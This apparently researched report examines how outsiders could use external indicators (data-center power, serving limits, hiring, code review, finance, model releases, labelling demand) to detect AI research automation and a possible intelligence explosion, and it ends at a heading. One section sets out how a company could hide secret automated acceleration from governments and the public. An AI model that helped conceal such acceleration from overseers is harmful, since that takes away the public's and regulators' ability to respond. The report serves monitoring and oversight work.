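# Combining weak external indicators into an early warning of AI research automation

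## What would an early warning of AI research automation have to detect?

AI research automation is the use of AI systems to do the work of building better AI. It ranges from a chatbot helping an engineer find a bug to a system designing, training and testing its own successor with no human involvement. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (Ord, 2026) traces the idea to the mathematician I. J. Good, who argued in 1965 that a machine better than people at every intellectual activity would also be better at designing machines, leading to an "intelligence explosion". Good was speculating, but companies now set target dates for automating research. *When AI Builds AI* (Toner, Beers et al., 2026), a report on a July 2025 workshop held by the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) at Georgetown University, cites OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, which wants a "true automated AI researcher"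 by March 2028.

A handful of companies hold most of the evidence about how far AI research has been automated. Outsiders have to rely on indirect signs, such as the companies' electricity use, hiring, publications, fundraising and the timing of model releases. An early warning would combine these signs to detect when automation passes an important threshold. Which threshold matters depends on what AI research involves and what might follow from automating it.

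### The work itself

Suppose a researcher suspects that a model would learn more from the same text if it saw the easy passages first. To test this, she designs an experiment that trains two small models identically except for the order of the text. Someone writes the code, starts the training runs on a cluster of chips, monitors them and restarts any that crash. When the runs finish, she compares the two models, decides whether the difference is real or due to chance, guesses whether it would hold in a much larger model, and chooses the next question to study.

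Toner and colleagues divide this work between the two main research jobs at AI companies. Research scientists propose hypotheses, design experiments, interpret odd results and decide which ideas deserve computing time. Research engineers write the code, keep the experiments running, look for bugs and build the datasets. The jobs overlap a good deal in practice.

AI has taken on the engineering in AI research faster than the science. According to *When AI builds itself*, from Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, Claude can work out on its own how to solve a loosely described engineering problem, and it matches or beats skilled people at carrying out a well-specified experiment. It is still much weaker at choosing which goals to pursue. An Anthropic project from April 2026 tested whether a weak model can reliably supervise a stronger one. Two human researchers worked on it for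 about a week and closed roughly 23% of the gap between the floor and the ceiling on the chosen measure. A team of Claude agents closed 97%, after 800 hours of combined work and about $18,000 of computing. The agents designed every experiment, but people had picked the problem and written the scoring rules. The result did not transfer cleanly to full-size models.

An alarm for research automation needs a threshold on a scale. IT之家's *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026) reports that Anthropic grades its own research using Epoch AI's levels, which run from zero, where AI plays no part, to five, where it works with no human involvement. At level four, the AI does most of a task from a high-level instruction and people only supervise. Anthropic placed about 26% of its research work at level four in August 2026, and none at level five. The alarm's designers have to choose whether it should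 sound when 26% of the work is at level four, when 80% is, or only at level five, and the signs visible from outside may look quite different at each point.

### The feedback loop

Automating AI research, unlike automating accounting, creates a feedback loop. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026) describes how better AI systems enlarge the effective research workforce, which then builds still better systems. Such loops are common in technology; better chips, for example, run the design tools that produce better chips. According to the paper, AI may be unusual in how much of the work on each new generation the previous one could do.

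The loop can run through software, chip technology, or chip production, according to *Three Types of Intelligence Explosion* by Forethought, a research group that studies the transition to advanced AI. Hardware loops are slow because someone has to build factories, whereas a company can use a software improvement in its own research almost at once. Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) counts as software the structure of the model, the training method, the data, and the "scaffolding", meaning the surrounding programs that let a model use tools or work in a team. A software-only intelligence explosion would be a feedback loop in which these improvements sharply speed up AI progress on the chips the company already has.

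A fixed stock of chips could support a growing workforce of automated researchers if algorithms became more efficient. Chan and colleagues estimate how large that workforce could be. OpenAI has enough chips for running models to produce something like ten trillion tokens (fragments of words) a day. On a set of AI research tasks, models used about half a million tokens on runs of up to eight hours, roughly a person's working day. Dividing the first number by the second gives the equivalent of 20 million researchers, give or take a factor of ten, compared with the thousands that leading companies employ. The estimate assumes AI systems that are as good as expert researchers and cost no more to run than today's models, so it describes a possible future workforce. If a better algorithm halved the computing needed per token, the same chips could support twice as many researchers.

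This makes outside monitoring harder, because chips are the easiest thing to count. They come from few factories, fill large buildings and draw a lot of power. Most proposals for governing AI rely on hardware for this reason, but Forethought warned in 2025 that rapid software progress would quickly make measures of computing power outdated for the leading developers.

Whether the loop could run on software alone remains disputed. Chan and colleagues list four frictions: ideas get harder to find, experiments need chips and data, some tasks may resist automation, and some steps take time (a large training run can last three months or more). The need for chips matters most for the software-only version. The limited data available suggest that a software-only explosion cannot happen if experiments must grow in step with the largest training runs to remain informative. It might happen if researchers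 can learn what they need from small experiments. Chan and colleagues call the evidence on this point mixed, but they think a software-driven explosion is possible and deserves urgent preparation.

### Three events that share a name

People often run all of this together under the term "recursive self-improvement". METR (2026), a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, found that some writers use it for any feedback from AI to its own improvement, others only for growth faster than exponential, and others only for a process with no people in it. Ord chooses the widest sense on purpose, one that covers a modest gain in speed and gains that quickly fizzle out. That suits a theorist. Someone building an alarm has to separate at least three events:

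- **Heavy automation.** AI systems do much of the research work.
- **Speed-up.** AI progress runs faster as a result.
- **Self-feeding speed-up.** Each gain in AI produces enough further research progress to keep the acceleration going, even if the company adds no people or chips.

The last of these is close to what Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026) call "self-sustaining acceleration" in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*. They stress that even full automation does not guarantee it, because ideas may become harder to find faster than the automated researchers improve, so Good was too quick to write "unquestionably".

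Heavy automation can happen with little speed-up, because research depends on chips as well as labour. When Anthropic stated that its overall research speed-up was "well short of" double, a second METR note (2026) pointed out that individual researchers could still be more than twice as productive. The METR researcher guessed that they would have to be about 3.5 times as productive for the whole enterprise to go twice as fast. *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive*, from the AI safety group Redwood Research, put the figure at around five and read Anthropic's own estimate as implying about forty. These measures of productivity are not identical, but informed estimates still differ widely. Even an outsider who knew exactly how much faster Anthropic's staff were working would not know how much faster AI was improving. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and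 Scenario Analysis* (2026) also raises the possibility that more automation is needed just to keep up the current pace.

Progress can also speed up without causing further speed-up. Cunningham and colleagues expect "growth spurts", since AI will help more with some parts of model-building than with others. If a piece of code runs at half its maximum possible efficiency, even the best AI engineer can double its speed only once. Progress may also speed up for reasons unrelated to automation, such as a company buying more chips.

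The reverse case is more awkward, because the loop begins to amplify itself and nothing looks different. *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (Burtsev, 2026) compares this to an epidemic. A disease spreads when each case causes more than one new case, and it can cross that threshold while few people are sick. In Burtsev's model, AI progress amplifies itself when each improvement causes more than an equal amount of further improvement. Just past that threshold, progress looks ordinary until several generations of models have gone by. A burst of spending can also speed up progress without moving the threshold. Burtsev concludes that rapid progress is neither necessary nor sufficient evidence that the loop is amplifying itself. The model is simple and nobody has measured its main quantities, but this conclusion doesn't depend much on the details.

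Cunningham and colleagues calculate that the loop sustains itself if a one-point rise on a general index of AI capability raises research productivity by at least 15%. They put the actual gain per point at around 9% since coding agents appeared, and rising. They call this a back-of-the-envelope estimate, and it should be treated as one. Taken at face value, it means that in September 2026 heavy automation was well under way but a self-feeding speed-up had not begun.

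### Four ways automation might go

Participants at the CSET workshop repeatedly misunderstood one another because they pictured automation differently. Toner and colleagues describe four views of it.

In the *explosion* picture, AI takes over an ever larger fraction of the research. The boost to productivity grows from perhaps 20% to ten times, a hundred times and a thousand times, and the faster pace clears each obstacle soon after it appears. The *fizzle* picture begins the same way, with AI taking over more and more of the research, but the research yields too little per unit of effort and computing to drive further gains, and capabilities level off early.

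The third picture is named after *Amdahl's law*, a rule from computer science that speeding up one part of a process helps only until the other parts become the bottleneck. If coding takes half the time in a project and AI makes it instant, the project finishes twice as fast, and no further improvement in AI coding can speed it up more. Anthropic saw a small instance of this when Claude began producing far more code and human review became a new bottleneck. In the last picture, the *expanding pie*, people keep finding that further progress requires new kinds of work that AI cannot yet do. Progress may be very rapid, but researchers remain central to it.

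| Picture | Does AI do much of the research? | Does progress speed up? | Does the speed-up feed itself? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Explosion | Yes, eventually all of it | Yes | Yes |
| Fizzle | Yes | At most for a while | No |
| Amdahl's law | In some areas | Up to a ceiling | No |
| Expanding pie | Yes, but human work keeps changing | Possibly a great deal | Not without people |

An alarm tied to heavy automation could sound in all four of these worlds, but an explosion would follow in only one. Better data may not settle which world we are in. Toner and colleagues found that each camp could fit contrary evidence into its own view. When a model struggles to operate a mouse and keyboard, one observer sees a limit on its general intelligence and another sees poor tooling that someone will soon fix. An alarm for a self-feeding speed-up would be far more useful to a government, but the evidence for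 it is much harder to get. It is probably best to keep a separate estimate for each event.

An outsider also cannot wait for the change to show up in the wider economy. Cunningham and colleagues distinguish narrow abilities, which help to improve algorithms, from broad ones, which raise economic output, and the narrow abilities could advance rapidly without the broad ones. Some of the workshop's participants expected such a lag between automated research and large effects elsewhere. The lag would give governments time to respond if someone had noticed what was happening inside the laboratory.

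### Why look from outside

The companies see all of this first. Their researchers often start using a new model before its public release, and Chan and colleagues warn that substantial automation could happen without outsiders seeing any sign of it. The workshop's most troubling scenario is an enormous, secret acceleration with few visible effects until the resulting systems start to act in the world.

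The simplest remedy would be for companies to report what they know. Some do, but at their own discretion, and Toner and colleagues describe the result as patchy. Collecting the data takes effort, and companies have little reason to do it. Some of the data is commercially sensitive, and a company seeking investors may prefer to release figures that support its pitch. In September 2026, Chan and colleagues judged that existing legal reporting rules either do not adequately cover the use of AI in a company's own research or do not specify which indicators to report.

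Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* starts from the premise that outsiders cannot see what goes on inside AI companies. It offers three sets of figures and a plan to bring in independent evaluators. This is an improvement, but it covers only one company, which can stop publishing at any time. Important numbers are also missing across the industry. Cunningham and colleagues looked for data on the share of research budgets spent on running AI models as researchers, perhaps the most direct financial sign of automation, and found none. External evidence would be a poor substitute for that number, but it could serve as a check on what companies choose to publish and as a fallback when they publish nothing.

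### Hits, misses and false alarms

An *external indicator* is something observable from outside that may change when an event happens. If a woman wants to know whether the house across the street is on fire but cannot go in, her external indicators are the things she can see, hear or smell from her own window. For AI research automation, an external indicator is anything visible from outside a company that may change once AI does the company's research.

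A *leading indicator* changes before the event it signals, while a *lagging indicator* changes afterwards. Toner and colleagues class tests of AI ability as possible leading indicators, because a model must be able to do a job before a company can hand the job over. Hiring is a lagging indicator. A company might sideline its junior engineers for months before it stops recruiting them, so a fall in job adverts could come late.

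If someone sees smoke and calls the fire brigade, the call is a *hit* if a house is burning and a *false alarm* if the smoke came from a barbecue. If a house is burning and they don't call, that is a *miss*. Hits and false alarms tend to rise together, because someone who calls at the first wisp of smoke will catch nearly every fire but also report many barbecues.

How seriously the brigade should take her call also depends on the *base rate*, the probability of a fire in a given period before anyone has looked out of the window. On a street with one house fire in twenty years and a barbecue every fine Saturday, almost all smoke comes from barbecues, and sharper eyes help only so much. The three events have very different base rates. Heavy automation was already common by late 2026, at least at the companies that publish figures, so an alarm for it would rarely be wrong but would tell people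 little they didn't already know. A self-feeding speed-up in AI has no past cases to count, so any base rate for it has to rest on argument.

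## Which indicators can outsiders see, and what else could explain each one?

Every external indicator of AI research automation could also have an innocent explanation, most commonly company growth. *An update on AI's most important number* (You and Bye, 2026) reports that OpenAI's annualized revenue tripled in a year, from $13 billion to over $40 billion. A company growing that fast buys more chips, uses more electricity and hires more people even if AI does none of its research.

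Automation should show up mainly as a change in ratios. A company that uses AI as research staff runs many copies of its own models, so a larger share of its inference (running trained models) would serve the company itself rather than customers. It would also spend more on computing for each dollar it pays its researchers, and its models might improve more for each chip it buys. Outsiders can rarely see these ratios and have to guess at them from totals, such as the megawatts at a site or the number of job adverts.

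### Data-center power

A data center that draws 200 megawatts is hard to hide. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks the AI industry, finds large sites through news reports, company announcements and satellite images. It then combines the images with building permits and company disclosures to estimate how much power the computers can draw and how many AI chips that would run. Cooling equipment visible in the images helps with these estimates, because it has to remove the heat that chips produce from electricity. By September 2026 Epoch AI's *AI data centers* covered 86 sites, with an estimated 44% of the world's AI computing power. *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery*, from the Federation of American Scientists (FAS), recommends the images as an independent check because permits and company publications are not enough on their own.

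Automating AI research would raise a company's power use if the company added chips to run the automated researchers. But a software-only intelligence explosion would, by definition, run on chips the company already had. The company could move 100,000 of them from serving customers to running experiments, and satellite images would not show the change. Even without such a switch, it is hard to tell what a site is used for because, as Epoch AI notes, companies may use the same data centers to run experiments, train models and serve customers. Epoch AI's *Google Omaha* entry names Google DeepMind as the user of a Nebraska site but marks this "speculative".

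Power is also an imperfect guide to computing capacity, because newer chips do more with each watt. Epoch AI estimates that in September 2026 the Omaha site had computing capacity equal to 199,000 Nvidia H100 chips, on 237 megawatts. It projects that by the third quarter of 2028 the site will have the equivalent of 904,000 H100s on 395 megawatts, or about 4.5 times the computing capacity on 1.7 times the power.

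Working out which company uses which chips adds more guesswork. Some developers rent most of their computing power, so Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026) describes how to estimate what each one uses, whoever owns the hardware. Epoch AI put DeepMind's computing power at the end of 2025 at roughly 1 million to 2.5 million H100-equivalents. The range is wide because outsiders do not know how Google divides its chips among its research lab, cloud customers and other products. DeepMind could double its computing power within that range without outsiders being sure it had. World totals are even less useful because, as Epoch AI has pointed out, much AI computing goes to organisations other than the top labs.

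More customers and bigger training runs would explain almost any rise in a company's power use. Power use is still worth tracking because it limits how many automated researchers the company could run.

### Serving capacity

Serving capacity is the computing power a company uses to answer its customers' requests. Suppose a company uses 600,000 of its million chips to serve customers. If its managers decide that automated researchers are worth more than some of those customers and move 200,000 of the serving chips to research, the company loses a third of its serving capacity. It then has to ration the rest, which it can do by lowering its rate limits (caps on how much each customer may use in a given time), raising its prices or withdrawing a product that needs a lot of computing. Anyone with an account can watch for these changes.

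A popular product leads to the same rationing. In April 2026 Anthropic's servers were not keeping up with demand, according to Axios' *AI's compute wars* (2026), and paying customers kept running into usage limits and outages. AI companies often have to buy capacity before they know what demand will be, and Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, had signalled that he would rather lose customers for a while than buy too much. Training needs chips as well, and Anthropic schedules it around peak hours, so a week of tighter limits may only mean that a large training run is under way. Companies also use limits to compete for customers. When Anthropic capped use at peak times, OpenAI responded by promising to double its own limits.

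OpenAI's decision in March 2026 to withdraw Sora, its video app, shows how hard it is to interpret a single case. Sora used a lot of computing power, and Axios' *OpenAI to discontinue Sora video app* (2026) described a shortage of it at all the leading AI companies, in both research and commercial work. Someone looking for signs of research automation could easily take the withdrawal as one. The Decoder, a technology news site, gave a more ordinary explanation, that OpenAI wanted the computing power for coding tools and business customers.

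An analyst could try to tell these explanations apart by asking where the capacity went. If OpenAI gave it to other customers, those customers should see looser limits or new services. Internal use would become more likely if limits tightened across all of a company's products while its chip stock kept growing and sales rose too slowly to explain the tightening.

Automation could also lead the company to loosen its usage limits and cut its prices, if automated researchers found a way to answer requests with half the chips. So neither tight nor generous limits are strong evidence of automation by themselves.

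In *Measuring AI R&D Automation*, Chan, Padarath and colleagues (2026) propose a better measure, which is how a company divides its computing among training, experiments, internal inference and customers. Growth alone should raise internal and customer inference together, so a rise in internal inference relative to customer inference would point towards automation. But market conditions and investors' demands also affect the split, and a more efficient algorithm can reduce the computing an activity needs. Companies also treat the figures as highly sensitive. Outsiders can make rough estimates from a company's spending, but these would miss the finer detail.

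### Hiring and headcount

A company that automates its research may hire more researchers before it needs fewer. Once AI takes over the coding, a researcher who used to spend half her time on it is worth about twice as much to the company, which then has good reason to hire more researchers. That reason disappears only when AI can choose and interpret the experiments too. Chan, Padarath and colleagues therefore warn that headcount could stay high, or even rise, as long as some human task slows the rest. An outsider who sees research hiring grow cannot tell from that alone whether AI does none of the work or nine-tenths of it.

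A company's mix of staff may be more informative than its total headcount. Toner and colleagues suggest watching for a company that lays off entry-level research engineers while hiring research scientists, which could mean that it expects AI to replace the engineers soon. Chan, Padarath and colleagues would also track how widely performance varies among researchers. This variation should grow if AI tools make their best users far more productive than their colleagues. Salaries or computing budgets might reflect the change, but very few outsiders see those.

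Outsiders can see some hiring data on LinkedIn, where many people list their jobs, and in Epoch AI's *Leading AI companies*, which includes a daily archive of job postings at Anthropic and OpenAI. Denain and Hutcheson (2026), in *What do frontier AI companies' job postings reveal about their plans?*, found that research made up only 12% of open roles at Anthropic in early March 2026, and 7% at OpenAI. Such low shares are roughly what one would expect if AI were replacing researchers, but a hiring spree in sales would also lower research's share. Sales and related roles were the largest category at both companies, with 31% of openings at Anthropic and 28% at OpenAI. If a company with 50 research openings out of 250 adds 150 sales openings, research falls from 20% of openings to 12.5%, even though the company is looking for just as many researchers.

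Job postings are a rough measure in other ways. One advert may lead to ten hires or none, and a team with twenty openings may be large and growing or may not exist yet. Job titles also don't always show who does research.

Another indicator is revenue per employee. Epoch AI's *The finances of AI* gives about $14 million for Anthropic and $6.5 million for OpenAI in May 2026, above any other technology company in the Forbes Global 2000, a list of the world's largest public companies. Epoch AI suggests that continued rapid growth in this figure could reflect productivity gains from AI. But a popular product that a small staff can sell to millions would also raise it, and the figure covers all employees, not just researchers.

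Research staff may also shrink because funding runs out, the job market shifts or the company changes direction. A fall in staff while revenue and computing power were still growing would be fairly good evidence of automation, since a company in trouble would probably also cut back on chips. But this combination would probably appear only once automation was far advanced.

### Publications and code releases

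Automation could lead a company to publish more, because automated researchers can produce papers in bulk. Chan, Winter and colleagues describe an early system that generated research ideas, ran the experiments and wrote a paper that passed peer review at a workshop of a leading machine-learning conference. But automation could also lead a company to publish less, because a company whose AI makes valuable discoveries may prefer to keep them secret. A count of papers is therefore nearly useless unless the analyst already knows which effect is stronger.

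A company may also disclose less for reasons unrelated to automation. In 2024, before AI did much of their research, many leading developers stopped disclosing how much computing they used for pre-training, the main stage of building a model. They probably did this to avoid helping competitors.

Public code is more promising because a typical open-source project shows who submitted each proposed change, who reviewed it and what they discussed. Some AI tools also label the changes they write. If labelled changes become more common while human comments on each change become rarer, people are probably relying on AI to check code as well as write it. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) uses this approach to compare trends in human review with evidence of AI use in leading open-source AI projects up to June 2026.

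The method has two weak points. Programmers may start or stop labelling AI-written code without changing how they work, although Cursor, which makes a coding tool, has proposed a common standard for the labels. More importantly, the companies that matter most keep their main code private. Open-source projects can show how far AI has spread through AI engineering in general, but an analyst has to assume that the leading companies are at least as far along. That assumption seems safe for writing code, but it is less safe for choosing experiments, which leaves few traces in code.

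Public information can also support a forecast. In *Automating AI Research*, Clark (2026) used it to estimate at least a 60% chance of AI research with no human involvement by the end of 2028. Jack Clark works at Anthropic, but he presents the estimate as based on public information. People can use such a forecast to decide when to start paying attention, but it cannot show that a particular company has crossed a threshold.

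Companies also publish statements about their own use of AI, and some are specific. Google has said that its staff use AI in almost all work that involves writing code, technical design or generating research ideas, "to different degrees depending on the task". The statement is hard to use as an indicator because outsiders don't know the degrees.

### Finance

A company that replaces researchers with AI pays less in salaries and more for computing. Chan, Padarath and colleagues turn this into a measure they call the capital share:

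*capital share = computing costs for research ÷ total research spending*

A company that spends $4 billion on research computing and $2 billion on research staff and other costs has a capital share of 67%. If it spends an extra $4 billion the next year on AI agents that design and run experiments, the share rises to 80%. The share would also reach 80% if the extra $4 billion went into one enormous training run while people kept doing all the research. Higher chip prices or waste would push it up too. To separate these cases, an analyst needs to know what the computing was for, so Chan, Padarath and colleagues suggest reading the capital share together with how the computing was divided among uses.

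Private companies do not usually publish their accounts, so outsiders estimate their spending from press reports. Epoch AI used reporting by the news outlet The Information to estimate that Anthropic spent about $9.7 billion in 2025. About $4.1 billion went on research computing, $2.7 billion on computing for customers, and the remaining $2.9 billion on staff and everything else, which Epoch AI could not divide further. Computing therefore made up between 59% and 100% of research spending, depending on how much of the $2.9 billion went on research. That range is wide enough that a large shift in research spending from staff to computing could go unnoticed.

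Publicly traded companies disclose more. MiniMax and Z.ai, two Chinese AI developers, went public in Hong Kong in January 2026, and their filings state how much they spent on research computing. Epoch AI compared those amounts with the computing used in their models' final training runs, matching each spending period with the models released a quarter later. Subtracting the final runs removes much of the main innocent explanation for a rising share, but the remainder still mixes experiments designed by people with those designed by AI.

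Chip orders and fundraising are easier to follow but less informative. Epoch AI estimates that Broadcom, which produces Google's custom AI chips, shipped roughly 800,000 of them in the third quarter of 2026, but shipments don't show what buyers will run on the chips. Large fundraising rounds are also weak evidence of automation, because the largest labs would need outside money even if people did all their research. According to Epoch AI's *Will financing bottleneck AI compute?* (2026), these labs plan infrastructure that costs tens to hundreds of billions of dollars, far more than their current profits.

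Another indicator is revenue, which Todd favours in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* as the measure that companies find hardest to game, since customers who pay more are probably getting something more useful. Faster revenue growth across the industry could mean that AI is improving faster, but it can also happen when no company's growth speeds up. If one company earns $10 billion and triples its revenue every year, while another earns $1 billion and grows tenfold, their combined revenue goes from $11 billion to $40 billion, then $190 billion, then $1,270 billion. The total grows 3.6 times in the first year, 4.8 times in the second and 6.7 times in the third, though each company's growth rate stays the same. Todd notes that OpenAI has been growing three- to fourfold a year and Anthropic about tenfold, so the combined rate rises as Anthropic becomes a larger part of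 the total.

### Timing and size of model releases

If AI research speeds up, better models should arrive sooner, or each should improve more on the last. Release dates and test scores are public, and independent groups can run many of the tests themselves. But the same progress can look fast or slow depending on how often a company releases models. A company whose models improve by twelve points a year on some test can release two models six points apart or six models two points apart. It can also release new versions frequently by training an existing model further instead of repeating the main training run. A competitor's launch may also prompt it to release a model sooner.

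Automation might make releases rarer. Toner and colleagues point out that a company may keep its best model to itself for longer if automated research becomes important to its competitive advantage. Outsiders would then see a slowdown while progress inside the company was speeding up. It would be very useful to know the gap between the company's best internal model and its best public one, but outsiders depend on the company to disclose it.

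The computing needed to reach a fixed score is more informative than the release date. If this year's model needs half as much computing as last year's to reach the same score, efficiency has doubled. Chan, Padarath and colleagues argue that we should expect large, sustained gains of this kind if automation were producing better algorithms and data more quickly. Outsiders can work out at least rough figures from existing test results and estimates of training runs.

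Efficiency can rise for other reasons, including a larger supply of chips, because some ideas work better at a larger scale. Chan, Padarath and colleagues cite a comparison between the transformer, the design behind today's language models, and an older design called the LSTM. The transformer was 6.3 times as efficient in small training runs, but 26 times as efficient in runs thirty times larger. A company that only buys more chips may therefore get more out of a discovery it made years ago, and outsiders could mistake this for a burst of better research.

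Once a model gets nearly everything on a test right, even a big jump in ability hardly moves the score. By early 2026, Claude Opus 4.6 had reached the top of all Anthropic's tests of hacking ability. The cost of training a model to a middling score can also fall while the best achievable score stays the same.

Even so, efficiency is probably the best external evidence of a speed-up, because it comes closest to measuring the speed-up directly. It is much weaker evidence of whether people or AI systems did the research.

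### Expert data labelling

Demand for data labelling gets less attention as an indicator. AI companies pay people to write example answers, grade their models' outputs and design practice tasks. For advanced models they want specialists, such as doctors, lawyers and programmers. A company would need far fewer of these experts if its model could set its own exercises, attempt them, mark the results and learn from the marks in every subject that matters. A sharp drop in demand for experts might therefore be an early outward sign of such a model.

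Most of this evidence would have to come from the pay rates and recruitment adverts of the contractors who supply the experts, and from what their workers say online. Denain and Hutcheson found 27 openings for human data work at xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, but no dedicated labelling jobs at OpenAI, Anthropic or DeepMind. Those three mostly outsource the work or keep the hiring hidden.

Demand for expert answers may fall for more ordinary reasons. A contractor may lose one big client, a company short of money may cut its budget, or the answers may turn out not to help much. In mathematics and coding, where a computer can check whether an answer is right, companies already train models on the models' own attempts. That reduces the need for human examples in those subjects but doesn't mean that AI is running the research.

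Demand could also rise for a while. As models master ordinary tasks, companies may look for rarer and more expensive experts to write harder ones. They may also spend more on simulated workplaces for models to practise in, which Anthropic was hiring people to build in March 2026. Tracking many contractors would reduce the effect of any single firm's fortunes, but would not show why the whole market had moved. This indicator is weak, and perhaps most useful for prompting an analyst to look more closely at the others.

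### Could a company keep it secret?

This section has so far assumed that the company isn't trying to hide anything, but it might have reasons to. News that a company's AI was rapidly speeding up its own research could spur competitors to race harder, attract foreign spies and prompt its government to regulate the project or take it over. The company would also have less reason to sell its best model if the model was most valuable when used internally.

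Large secret projects tend to leak because many people know about them, and automation would reduce that number. A few senior researchers could direct thousands of AI agents, which, unlike employees, do not talk to friends about their work. The company could record everything the agents did and erase their memories afterwards. It could also use AI to monitor employees' computers, and split the staff into teams that each knew only a little. It could move engineers it no longer needed to other projects instead of laying them off, so headcount would barely change. If an employee did speak out without supporting documents, people might dismiss the claim as hype because they have heard so many excited claims about AI.

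Outsiders can see data centers being built, but they mostly can't see how they are used. Construction would largely come before the feedback loop began, and a data center full of chips answering customers looks just like one full of chips running automated researchers. Outsiders might still work out that a company has far more chips than its customers could be using. To do so, they would need the number of chips, the number of customer requests and the computing each request takes. Even the number of chips may be only a rough estimate, as it is for DeepMind.

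A company that kept its best model secret would still need investors, who like to see products and users. It could sell its older models to the public, or license a better one to a few rich clients, such as trading firms. Suppose the automated research project cost between $10 billion and $100 billion. Epoch AI estimates that Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on computing and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026 alone. At that rate, $10 billion is about three months of spending and $100 billion is about two and a half years. A company of this size might only need to redirect part of its ordinary budget, without raising special funds. Epoch AI's study of Anthropic also concluded that financing was unlikely to be the immediate limit on its growth in computing.

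The revenue behind that budget is a bigger obstacle to secrecy. Customers provide it, and they can leave for a competitor with better public models. While several companies are close in capability, keeping the best model private for long could cost a company billions. It might also lose what it learns from how customers use its newest system. If the company is publicly traded, it also has to publish its accounts. A government-funded project would face less of this pressure, though more officials would know about it.

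Complete secrecy over a long period therefore seems unlikely, especially with foreign intelligence services looking. But a company can keep outsiders uninformed without an elaborate conspiracy, by publishing its usual products and accounts and not mentioning how much of its research it has automated. Chan, Padarath and colleagues warn that companies might understate automation for fear of government intervention. A company could also disguise individual indicators, for example by advertising research jobs it did not intend to fill.

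### How the indicators compare

The last column of the table is a judgement about each indicator on its own. "Weak" means that ordinary growth or competition would produce the same reading about as often as automation would. "Moderate" means that the reading should noticeably change an informed person's estimate but would not settle the question.

| Indicator | Expected direction under automation | Main rival explanation | Strength |
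|---|---|---|---|
| Data-center power | Up, or unchanged if the company reuses chips it already has | More customers and larger training runs | Weak |
| Serving capacity | Tighter limits and withdrawn products, or looser limits if efficiency improves | Demand growing faster than the supply of chips | Weak |
| Hiring and headcount | Research staff may rise at first, then fall close to full automation | Sales growth, funding and changes of strategy | Weak; moderate if research staff fall while revenue and computing grow |
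| Publications | Up or down | Competitive secrecy | Weak |
| Public code | More AI-written changes with less human review | Changes in how programmers label AI-written code | Moderate for automated coding; weak for the rest of research |
| Finance | Computing takes a larger share of research spending | Bigger training runs | Moderate if accounts separate research computing from final training runs; otherwise weak |
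| Model releases | Less computing needed for the same score; timing could go either way | More chips, better data and competitors' launches | Moderate for a speed-up; weak for automation itself |
| Expert data labelling | Down, perhaps after a rise | Automatically checked training data, or a contractor losing a client | Weak |

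## Did the outside indicators move as AI took over research work in 2025 and 2026?

During 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI published figures on how much of their own research AI was doing. We can compare those figures with the external indicators from the same months to see whether the indicators moved too. The test is rough because the companies chose what to publish and measured different things.

### What the companies reported

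Anthropic's longest series is about code. Claude wrote a single-digit percentage of the code that Anthropic merged (accepted into its shared programs) in early 2025, and over 80% in May 2026. Anthropic also reports that its engineers each contributed eight times as many lines a day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021 to 2024. It calls that figure "almost certainly an overstatement" of the gain in productivity, because it counts lines and ignores their quality. The share of merged code has a similar weakness, because Claude counts as the author even when an engineer explains a change in detail and sends it back twice before accepting it.

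The share of research work that Claude does with only high-level supervision comes closer to what people mean by automation. It rose from 1% to 26% in the five months to August 2026. By then Claude was writing all but a small share of merged code, but nearly three-quarters of the research work still needed closer human involvement.

Neither figure measures speed. Anthropic wrote in a public report in August that AI had sped up its research a good deal but had not yet doubled its pace. It hedged more in a private version, according to the commentator Brinsa's *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (2026). Anthropic's central estimate was a speedup of just under two times. The company thought this more likely too high than too low, but still found it plausible that the true figure was above two.

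The number two matters because Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, its rules for matching safeguards to risk, sets a threshold for "dramatic acceleration". Anthropic crosses it when its models are improving at twice the fastest pace it sustained before AI contributed much to the research, and AI automation is a plausible reason (Cotra 2026, *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*). In early November, Anthropic wrote in its S-1, the document a company files in the United States before selling shares to the public, that it "may imminently meet" this threshold.

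OpenAI measured its researchers' use of coding agents, which are AI programs that write and run code on their own. According to OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), published in September, the median researcher used them only modestly in January but by mid-August was using more than $600 worth a day at the prices outside developers pay. A tenth of the staff were using more than $7,000 a day by then. By November, OpenAI put the median at $2,400. The agents' total running time was less than the researchers' working time until June, but by mid-August there were 3.1 agent-workdays for every human workday. Running time measures effort, though, so an agent that spends eight hours on a failed repair adds as much to it as one that succeeds in the same time.

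The November follow-up, *The jagged frontier*, found that the share of tasks agents completed without help rose from 23% in March to 46% in October, for tasks that would take a person two to four hours. Success varied widely by type of work. Udinmwen (2026) reported in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* that agents succeeded on 79% of jobs that involved monitoring training runs but failed on 75% of those that involved writing inference code, which runs finished models.

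The success rate depends partly on which tasks researchers choose to delegate. It would rise without any improvement in the agents if researchers learned which tasks to keep for themselves, and it would understate any improvement if they delegated harder work. OpenAI found that its researchers delegated longer and higher-level tasks as the year went on, so the rise probably reflects better agents. But people still provided most of the direction. In the six months before September, more than half of the successful tasks of four to eight hours needed someone to intervene at least once, and high-level planning made up a minimal share of what the agents produced.

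| Period | Company | What it measured | Figure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early 2025 to May 2026 | Anthropic | Merged code written by Claude | Single digits to over 80% |
| Five months to August 2026 | Anthropic | Research work with only high-level supervision | 1% to 26% |
| August 2026 | Anthropic | Speed-up of research | Below double |
| Mid-August 2026 | OpenAI | Agent running time per human workday | 3.1 workdays |
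| March to October 2026 | OpenAI | Two-to-four-hour tasks that agents completed alone | 23% to 46% |

### How far to trust the figures

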